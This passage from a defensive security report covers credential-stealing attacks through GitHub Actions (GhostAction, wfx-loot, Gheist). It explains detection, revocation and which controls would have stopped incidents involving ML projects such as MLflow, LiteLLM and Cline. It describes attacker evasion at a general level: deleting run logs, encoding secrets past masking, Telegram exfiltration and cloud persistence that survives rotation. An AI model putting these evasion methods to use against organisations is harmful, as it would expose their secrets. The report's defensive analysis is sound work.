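| wfx-loot | 10 November | 4,837 | Tests of access in 61,764 repositories | Yes, in at least 1,835 |

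GhostAction's attacker used one developer's account to add a workflow disguised as a security audit to 318 repositories in 16 minutes (The Hacker News, *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories*, 2026). The workflow took each repository's secrets and searched every earlier version of the code for keys to cloud and AI services, including those developers had since deleted. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) names two AI projects, pyllama and chatllama, among the targets. Some repositories had been inactive for a decade, so the attacker was evidently working through everything the account could reach.

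The wfx-loot figures come from the security company Aikido. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports Aikido's first count of 1,806 repositories in which the program ran, and TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* gives the later count of 1,835. SafeDep counted 8,093 repositories that received malicious code, whether or not it ran. Both companies could see only public repositories.

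StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* points out that the wfx-loot attacker used valid tokens, as a developer would, and did not exploit a bug in GitHub Actions. GitHub had issued some of the tokens to the hosting company Fly.io's app, on behalf of users who had connected their accounts. StepSecurity found no evidence of a break-in at Fly.io and does not know how the attacker got the tokens. McCarthy and Ramati traced some of Gheist's tokens to programs that steal passwords from computers, and others to earlier attacks such as the one on Trivy.

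Much of the good configuration described so far did not stop these attackers. Rules for outsiders' pull requests did not apply, because GitHub treated the attackers as insiders. Pinned actions did not help, because the malicious code was in the project's own files. Gheist's workflow gave its repository token no permissions, as security guides recommend, but could still read the repository's other secrets.

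In July, GitHub introduced a hold for suspicious workflows. It stopped every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked, but Gheist succeeded in private repositories, which the hold does not cover. GhostAction and wfx-loot ran in public repositories months after GitHub introduced the hold. Wfx-loot usually hid in an existing workflow, which may have looked less suspicious than a new file, but GhostAction did add new files.

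The settings that still helped were those that limited what a single developer could do. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 10,431 of wfx-loot's test pull requests went to repositories that belonged to someone other than the account's owner, so a company can limit the damage by letting fewer people write to each repository. Requiring automated tests to pass before a change reaches the main branch was not enough, because wfx-loot could forge the results. A required review by another person should have been harder to fake. Gheist's workflows, however, ran on new branches without anyone having to merge them, so to protect secrets there, a company has to release them only to approved branches or after a person's approval.

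### Finding the intruder and revoking access

After running, wfx-loot usually reversed its change and deleted the run and its logs within a minute. This often left a gap in the workflow's run numbers, which an engineer would notice only by looking for it. The company's cloud logs are more useful because an intruder on GitHub cannot delete them. In the Gheist attacks, Amazon's logs showed workflows on strange branches taking on the company's roles.

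Blocking the attackers' internet addresses worked badly. On 12 November wfx-loot switched to sending stolen data through the messaging service Telegram. Gheist printed the secrets in GitHub's own logs, in an encoded form that GitHub did not mask, and then downloaded the logs, so it made no suspicious outside connection. GitHub is testing a firewall for its runners that so far only records connections. It could have shown wfx-loot's traffic to Telegram, but Gheist's connections would not have looked unusual.

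During the clean-up, the company first has to cut off the hijacked account by revoking its tokens, app permissions, login keys and open sessions. Since June, administrators of large companies on GitHub have been able to revoke all of one user's credentials at once. If the company replaces the other secrets before cutting off the account, the attacker can copy the new ones, as happened after the first theft at Trivy. Once the account is cut off, the company replaces every secret that the affected workflows could reach and checks that the old ones no longer work.

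Replacing secrets was not enough to end a wfx-loot break-in. The program could change an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it, and could add a permanent sign-in for the compromised repository to the victim's Azure applications. Both changes remain after every password and token is replaced, so victims have to find and reverse them in each cloud account. Zorz reports that 92% of the test pull requests were still open when Aikido counted them, which suggests that few victims had noticed anything.

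### The cases against the controls

In this table, "stopped" means the control would have stopped the attack in the form it took. "Limited" means it would have reduced the damage or made success less likely, and "no help" means it would have made no real difference. The organisation in the first column could have used each control itself, though signature checks also depend on its users.

| Case | Login and private network | Isolated jobs | Pinning and a one-day wait | Narrow or short-lived credentials | Second person's approval | Signature check | Revoking known leaks |
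|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mage AI and ShadowRay | Stopped | No help | No help | Limited | No help | No help | No help |
| MLflow webhook flaw | Stopped | No help | No help | Limited | No help | No help | No help |
| Databricks test | No help | Stopped | No help | Limited | No help | Stopped | No help |
| PyTorch test | No help | Stopped | No help | Limited | Limited | Limited | No help |
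| Ultralytics | No help | Limited | No help | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Amazon Q | No help | No help | No help | Stopped | Limited | No help | No help |
| Cline | No help | Limited | No help | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | Stopped |
| LiteLLM, March | No help | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No help | Limited | No help |
| OpenAI and Axios | No help | Limited | Stopped | No help | No help | Limited | Limited |
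| LiteLLM, October | No help | No help | No help | Limited | Limited | No help | Stopped |
| Hijacked accounts | No help | No help | No help | Limited | Limited | No help | Limited |

Some of these marks are debatable. For MLflow, the private network is marked "stopped" because attackers could get past the login on some servers through another flaw. For Databricks, "isolated jobs" means separate workspaces for analysts and engineers, and the signature check means clusters would run only scripts with an approved hash.

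Isolation is rated only "limited" for Cline because nobody has confirmed that the thief got in through the shared cache. The other ratings in that row are more certain because whoever published the package used a permanent npm token that Cline had meant to revoke. An approval step like the one npm later introduced would have held back that release.

For the March attack on LiteLLM, the table has "stopped" under short-lived credentials because the attackers published long after the scan, when such credentials would have expired. Attackers who knew about the expiry could have published during the scan if the scanner shared a machine with the release job. The table has "no help" under revocation for the same attack because LiteLLM did not yet know about the leak. Aqua Security did know about its own leak, and revoking all its leaked credentials would probably have stopped both attacks.

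At OpenAI, a separate signing job would have kept the malicious version of Axios away from the certificate, but that version could still have altered the application before that job signed it. A signature check is rated "limited" because it would have worked only if Axios released every version through a known workflow and OpenAI refused any version released another way.

No control would have stopped more than three of the eleven cases, and second approvals and signature checks would have stopped only one each. The count is weak evidence of each control's general value, because it covers only cases that became public, and several come from researchers who were looking for a particular weakness.

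### What the defences cost

The main drawback of requiring a second approval is the time it takes. If the payments company releases its public library twice a week and a colleague spends 15 minutes on each release, approvals take about 26 hours a year. That is not much, but some approvals will be needed at awkward moments, such as a Friday evening when customers are waiting for a fix. The company should decide in advance who can approve an emergency release, so that nobody has to relax the rule under pressure.

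Lockfiles, signatures and narrow cloud roles need upkeep. Each new task may need another permission, and a missing one stops the nightly training until someone adds it. To avoid this, teams end up giving training jobs administrator rights over the whole account. A secrets manager is also another system that must be working when the training runs.

Production security rules disrupt research most. A data scientist may want to try a package released yesterday, load a stranger's model and look at real transactions in one afternoon. Under those rules, experiments that took an hour may take days, and people will start using their own laptops and accounts. A separate research workspace with looser rules would avoid much of this, provided it holds only a sample of old transactions without card numbers and has no credential that can write to the production registry. An engineer then has to rebuild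 each successful experiment in the production pipeline, which might take a week or two for a new fraud model.
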